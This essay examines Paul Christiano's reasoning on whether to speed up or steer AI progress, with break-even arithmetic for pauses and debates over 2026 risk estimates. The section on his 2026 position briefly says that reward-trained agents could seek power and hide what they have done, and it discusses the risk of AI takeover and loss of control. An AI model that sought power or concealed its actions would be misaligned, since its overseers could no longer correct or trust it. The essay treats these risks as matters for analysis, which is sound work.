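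One commenter pointed to Steven Pinker's book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* as evidence that moral and technological progress have made people less violent. This is mostly evidence about the effects of being advanced. To show that speed helps, one would have to compare societies that reached the same level of development at different rates, and show that the faster ones were more cooperative. Christiano thought this kind of evidence was very hard to get right. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do find one effect of speed in their model. When people expect faster growth, they have more to lose, so the planner spends more on safety now, provided the planner looks that far ahead.

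The other argument from momentum is that slow growth might turn into no growth. Christiano saw little sign of this in the past thousand years, during which technology had advanced almost continuously despite setbacks. If growth did stop, the consequences would be serious. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly danger might be lower than it is now, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the century repeated enough times, humanity would eventually fail to survive it.

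Preventing a permanent stall would therefore be a trajectory change, even if ordinary growth policy achieved it. A one-year advance would not prevent the stall, because a civilisation that was going to get stuck at a certain level would get stuck there a year earlier.

### Whether anyone can steer

The reader who had brought up asteroids also doubted that anyone could act on Christiano's conclusion. The reader argued that people have sped up progress many times, but that it is unclear how to change its direction reliably or how to know that the new direction is better. Christiano answered that research on institutions, human thinking and decision-making had already produced successes and had room for more. The reader asked whether such work would have been better than general progress in 1800 or 1900. Another participant thought it might well have been, and suggested international cooperation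 and better legal systems. But the participant admitted that easy examples are hard to find because people tend to do the easy things anyway.

The objection is a serious one because Christiano estimated only about a tenfold advantage for differential progress. Someone who can produce twenty times as much general progress as differential progress with the same effort should do so, as long as general progress is good at all. But so few people work on specific dangers that a small sum can add substantially to that work. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. They think the true figure is much higher once regulation and work with mixed motives are included, but on Ord's figure $1 million would have raised the total by 1 percent. Raising world economic output by 1 percent is worth roughly a million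 times that sum.

The same disagreement recurs between people who put existential risk first and the progress studies movement, which studies what causes scientific and economic advance and how to get more of it. In a later discussion on the Forum, one contributor to the movement supported differential progress in principle but said he did not know what it would involve in practice. He also objected to measuring progress in years of head start, because he cared about the growth rate. After five hundred years, an economy growing at 3 percent a year would be more than a hundred times as large as it would be at 2 percent. The reply, based on Hanson's limits to growth, was that if civilisation lasts for millions of years, the higher rate mainly determines how soon it reaches those limits.

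The economist Tyler Cowen, a leading figure in progress studies, avoids that reply because he expects a much shorter future. He gives distant generations full weight but has estimated, half jokingly, that humanity has 700 or 800 years left. Over that period a higher growth rate could matter enormously, and he doubts that anyone can do much about the risk of extinction. But an expected 700 years implies a risk of about 0.14 percent a year, and halving that risk would double the expected length of the future. If much of the risk comes from new technology, faster growth may also bring extinction closer. A participant in the same discussion who had corresponded with Cowen said that he accepts that the far future matters in such calculations and thinks this is a reason to do the practical work of improving institutions, which was one of Christiano's examples of steering.

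## Which progress to speed up, and whether AI belongs to it

Christiano gave examples of steering at the end of the 2014 essay. He suspected that fighting poverty speeds up progress and helps people for the next two hundred years, but he saw little reason to think it improves the very long run. He ranked better decision-making, and probably higher intelligence, above other gains in productivity such as automation. He wrote that faster AI progress would be "a huge boon for this generation's welfare", but he thought it was probably more important to understand where AI was going, because that lowers the chance that AI develops badly, while faster progress only brings AI sooner.

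Christiano expected this kind of work to change the world much less than building AI would, but he did not count that against it. If his tenfold ratio applies here, a year spent understanding AI could change the world a fifth as much as a year spent advancing it and still do twice as much good.

When a reader asked what else belonged on the list, Christiano guessed that the social sciences help on balance and the hard sciences hurt, judged only by their effect on the mix of progress. He thought most improvement in institutions comes from people inside organisations trying to make them run better, with economists and other social scientists a distant second.

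### The origins of differential progress

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. The term covers both holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This approach can help even if every possible technology will eventually be invented. For example, a vaccine that can be adapted to any new virus within days is worth far more if it arrives before the tools for engineering viruses.

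Muehlhauser and Salamon widened the idea to intellectual work with AI in mind. They wanted research on making AI safe to outpace research on making it capable, so that the first superhuman systems would be safe. The essayist Brian Tomasik took the wider idea further. He thought technology as a whole tended to raise risk, with exceptions, and tentatively suggested speeding up the social sciences and the spread of cosmopolitan values relative to technology. Bostrom's original version doesn't cover that suggestion, because it only compares one technology with another.

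In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that if advancing everything would be bad, and advancing some parts would be good, then advancing the remaining parts is probably even worse. Suppose a one-year advance in everything is worth −1, and the moral and institutional part of it is worth +3. If the effects simply add up, the rest must be worth −4. Ord thinks technology, economic growth and science are the most likely to be among these harmful parts, since they made nuclear weapons and climate change possible, and that the argument might even support delaying them. The argument doesn't apply if advancing everything would be good. The effects also may not simply add up, since better institutions could turn a harmful technology into a useful one.

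AI is hard to sort in any such way. For example, a method that makes a language model follow instructions more reliably is a safety measure, but it also makes the model easier to sell.

### What an early year of AI progress costs

In 2023, in the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, Christiano tried to work out when faster AI progress does harm. He argued that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later. Suppose a discovery makes AI look as good today as it would otherwise have looked in a year. Investors, chip makers and newly trained researchers will respond, but they can't all move a year ahead, because building factories and learning a field take time. Christiano thought it plausible that the whole timeline would shorten by only half a year.

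The world then loses one early year and gets half a year back later, when AI is more capable and closer to being dangerous. Let an early year be worth 1 for the purpose of making AI go well, and a late year w. The net effect is

−1 + 0.5w,

which is zero when w = 2. If late years are worth more than twice as much as early ones, the discovery does more good than harm.

Christiano thought late years are worth more because people spend more on safety as the danger becomes visible, and researchers learn more from systems that resemble the dangerous ones. He thought most of the safety work then under way was less than a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe, though the average gap was smaller.

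The answer is sensitive to the half-year. If a share s of the year comes off the whole timeline, the break-even value is

w = 1/(1 − s).

At a share of four-fifths, a late year has to be worth five early ones. If the share is the whole year, nothing comes back later, so the discovery is harmful at any value of w. The best evidence offered in the discussion went against Christiano. A commenter from AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology to forecast AI, reported that in the group's data a large advance had no visible effect on the rate of progress afterwards. The commenter called the work very preliminary, and the data was limited.

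Christiano thought faster AI progress had probably gone from good to bad around the time of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. He thought the world would probably have been better off if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010. AI might then have reached its 2023 level by 2018, but further scaling would have been slower because developers would already have used up the easy gains, and society would have had longer to respond. By 2023 he thought faster progress was probably harmful, but less harmful than people would guess if they ignored the slowdown that would follow.

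He was not confident in this. He thought it fairly likely that he would later decide faster progress in 2023 had helped, because good safety work had only begun once there were systems in which people could study the risks directly. Faster progress would also have helped if a late year were worth ten early years, since the sum would then be −1 + 5, a gain of four early years. But if dangerous AI was very near, there would be little late time to gain, and faster progress could do serious harm.

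### Replies to the break-even argument

Conjecture argues in a post that early progress compounds. On the post's graph, a slight push near the start of an exponential curve brings dangerous AI much closer. A reader replied that exponential growth has no such effect. If AI capabilities double every year, a discovery that raises them by 10 percent brings every later milestone forward by about seven weeks, whether the milestone is five years away or twenty. The push on the graph looked slight only because the curve is flat there, but it shortened the remaining time by a third to a half.

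The reader's point holds whenever the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached. A discovery then saves exactly the time that everyone else would have needed to make it. Conjecture has a better case if success attracts money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Its staff made this argument about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They said the idea stayed within a small circle of hobbyists for years, and that publicity then made models more capable and drew in investment. Christiano answered that researchers inside the labs had often discussed the technique and that it spread once models were good enough to benefit from it, so the delay had almost no effect.

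Another objection is that advancing capabilities brings money and prestige, and one group can do it without anyone else's agreement. Conjecture therefore wanted overwhelming evidence before anyone advanced capabilities in the name of safety. This is a good reason to distrust a convenient estimate of w, though it doesn't show what the right estimate is.

Another alignment researcher objected that adding people can't speed up some research. In his example, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of work. Large teams can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 are split evenly among four lines of work, each of which takes 25 years however many people join, because people must build new concepts before anyone can improve on them. Suppose AI that matches human abilities is 26 years away, and a discovery brings it two years closer. Even if that discovery lets the teams finish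 all the parallel work, the lost time is fatal because only 24 years remain for the 25-year lines.

For that kind of research, a late year is worth no more than an early one, so w is 1 and the net effect is to lose half a year. Christiano disagreed that alignment depends on long sequences of this sort, and complained that the argument came with no evidence. The argument rests largely on analogies with mathematics and physics, such as the years Einstein needed for general relativity, and neither side had measurements.

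Christiano was less worried about safety research that happens to make AI more capable. He estimated that safety researchers were at most 1 to 10 percent of all AI researchers, and that they advanced capabilities about a tenth as much as they would if they were trying to. He assumed that a month of faster capabilities does ten times as much harm as a month of faster safety research does good. Multiplying these three numbers puts the harm at 1 to 10 percent of the safety work's benefit, and he thought further corrections brought it down to about 1 percent. He said the main dispute was over how much safety researchers advance capabilities. Many of them would say they do so about as much as if they were trying to, or even ten times as much for the best alignment work. At ten times as much, the harm could equal or exceed the benefit.

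Christiano thought single decisions changed the timeline very little. He estimated that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. A critic in the same exchange estimated eight to sixteen weeks.

In 2023, Christiano still thought that people who worry about extinction should want AI to arrive more slowly and smoothly. He thought OpenAI was probably bad, on balance, for humanity's long-term safety. Anthropic, a rival developer, had a better case in his view because it sped up AI less and was more likely to be careful. He would not have followed Anthropic's plan himself, though.

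### Christiano's position in 2026

Christiano's role on OpenAI's board is to help oversee safety, and he said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices. In his September statement, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent in the next year and 15 percent in the next three. He said he meant the numbers to convey his beliefs and had no precise model behind them.

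His main reason was that AI may soon take over AI research. Better training methods would then produce more and better automated researchers, which would improve the methods again. He thought this loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, though the evidence was very uncertain. If so, the first six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the near-decade since the invention of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Companies also train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done.

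The statement did not call for a pause. Christiano said that developers could slow down as necessary, and that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries.

According to Patel's summary of their interview, Christiano had gone further by November and argued that the labs should pause algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for building AI, until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligent system while it was still being developed, and the labs could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. In the interview Christiano gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and said the risk of an AI takeover in that year looked more like 10 percent than 1 percent. His earlier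 estimate of 4 percent could fit that description, so it doesn't prove that his estimate had risen.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes a longer pause, lasting until both security and alignment are ready. Better security is a large engineering job, but according to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. A pause that waited for an approach with better odds could last a very long time.

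In a lecture in Toronto that month, he argued that AI had brought more advances in mathematics in October than in the previous decade (BetaKit, 2026: *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*). He called this an alarming warning shot and asked what would happen if machine learning research sped up in the same way.

Christiano still ranks the direction of AI above its speed, as he did in 2014, but he now draws a stronger conclusion from that ranking. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes progress in safety, the ability to judge risks, and the ability to restrain capabilities when safety requires it. In 2014 Christiano recommended the ability to judge risks, in the form of understanding where AI was going, and in 2026 he also recommends restraint.

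Automated AI research could undermine the 2014 assumption that problems and solutions speed up together, because it would speed up AI far more than it would speed up lawmaking, security work or human understanding of AI systems. It might also speed up alignment research, and Patel reports that the current hope is for AI systems to solve alignment during the acceleration. If they did so quickly enough, that assumption would hold again.

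The 2023 arithmetic also applies to a pause. A one-year pause gains a year now, but if hardware and money keep building up in the meantime, progress is faster afterwards and half a year is lost later. The net gain is 1 − 0.5w, where w is the value of late time relative to time now. If w was above 2 in 2023, pausing then would have been a net loss. If superintelligence may be only a year away, the present is already late time, so w is close to 1 and a pause is a net gain. A pause that fixes security also makes it possible to slow down again later.

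Forecasters disagree about whether the present is late. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects superintelligence in 2027, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the automation company Mechanize. Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that AI will surpass every human expert through a rapid acceleration before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent. If Erdil's median is right, a pause now would still fall in the early years, when time is less valuable. At the head of the episode, Patel quotes a similar point: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Kokotajlo and Erdil still agreed that the risk was high enough to need a serious plan.

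Others inside the industry had also begun to argue for a slower pace. In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the phrase in two essays. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's second essay proposes a legal speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the same essay's announcement that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

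### The interests of people alive today

As Bostrom noted, speed matters more to anyone who cares mainly about people already living. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He still calls for a slower pace. Christiano felt the same conflict in 2014. He wrote that slowing growth substantially would hurt people alive today, and especially their children and grandchildren, and that he was uncomfortable hurting those around him for the sake of a greater total good.

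A rough calculation shows how much a delay could harm people alive today. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. Suppose advanced AI would have saved all of them and given them very long lives. Then, for people alive today, a one-year delay is about as bad as a 0.75 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

The figure is similar if AI improves life without lengthening it. If a year with advanced AI is worth two ordinary years, someone with forty years left would get the equivalent of 80 ordinary years if AI arrived now. A one-year delay would reduce that to 79, a loss of 1.25 percent.

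So even on this view, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of a fatal catastrophe by more than about one percentage point. Christiano's estimate for loss of control is 15 percent over three years, and he believes that most people could die if humanity permanently loses control of a superintelligence. If everyone would die, a delay that removed a twelfth of that risk would be worthwhile. Someone who puts the whole risk at half a percent should oppose the delay even if it would remove all of that risk. An eighty-year-old has much more reason to hurry than the average person, because their chance of dying within the year is roughly one in twenty.

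These calculations assume that a pause ends on time. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that it probably wouldn't. On this view, AI progress in the short run depends on a huge flow of investment that sustains itself while confidence lasts, so a pause would break the momentum and restarting would be hard. To wolajacy, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, because everyone now alive would then die anyway.

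A pause that became permanent would be a trajectory change, and people who care about the long run would have to take it as seriously as extinction. If a future without superintelligence would be worth almost nothing compared with one that has it, a 5 percent chance of losing it for ever could cancel out a five-percentage-point cut in the risk of catastrophe. But according to the post, computer chips would keep improving as civilisation advances, which points to a long delay more than a permanent halt.

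The two outlooks differ most over a long delay. Over twenty years, at least 15 percent of the people now alive would die, so the delay could harm them as much as Christiano's entire three-year risk. By Christiano's estimate of how slowly the universe's resources run down, the same delay would reduce the value of the long-run future by at most one part in 500 million.
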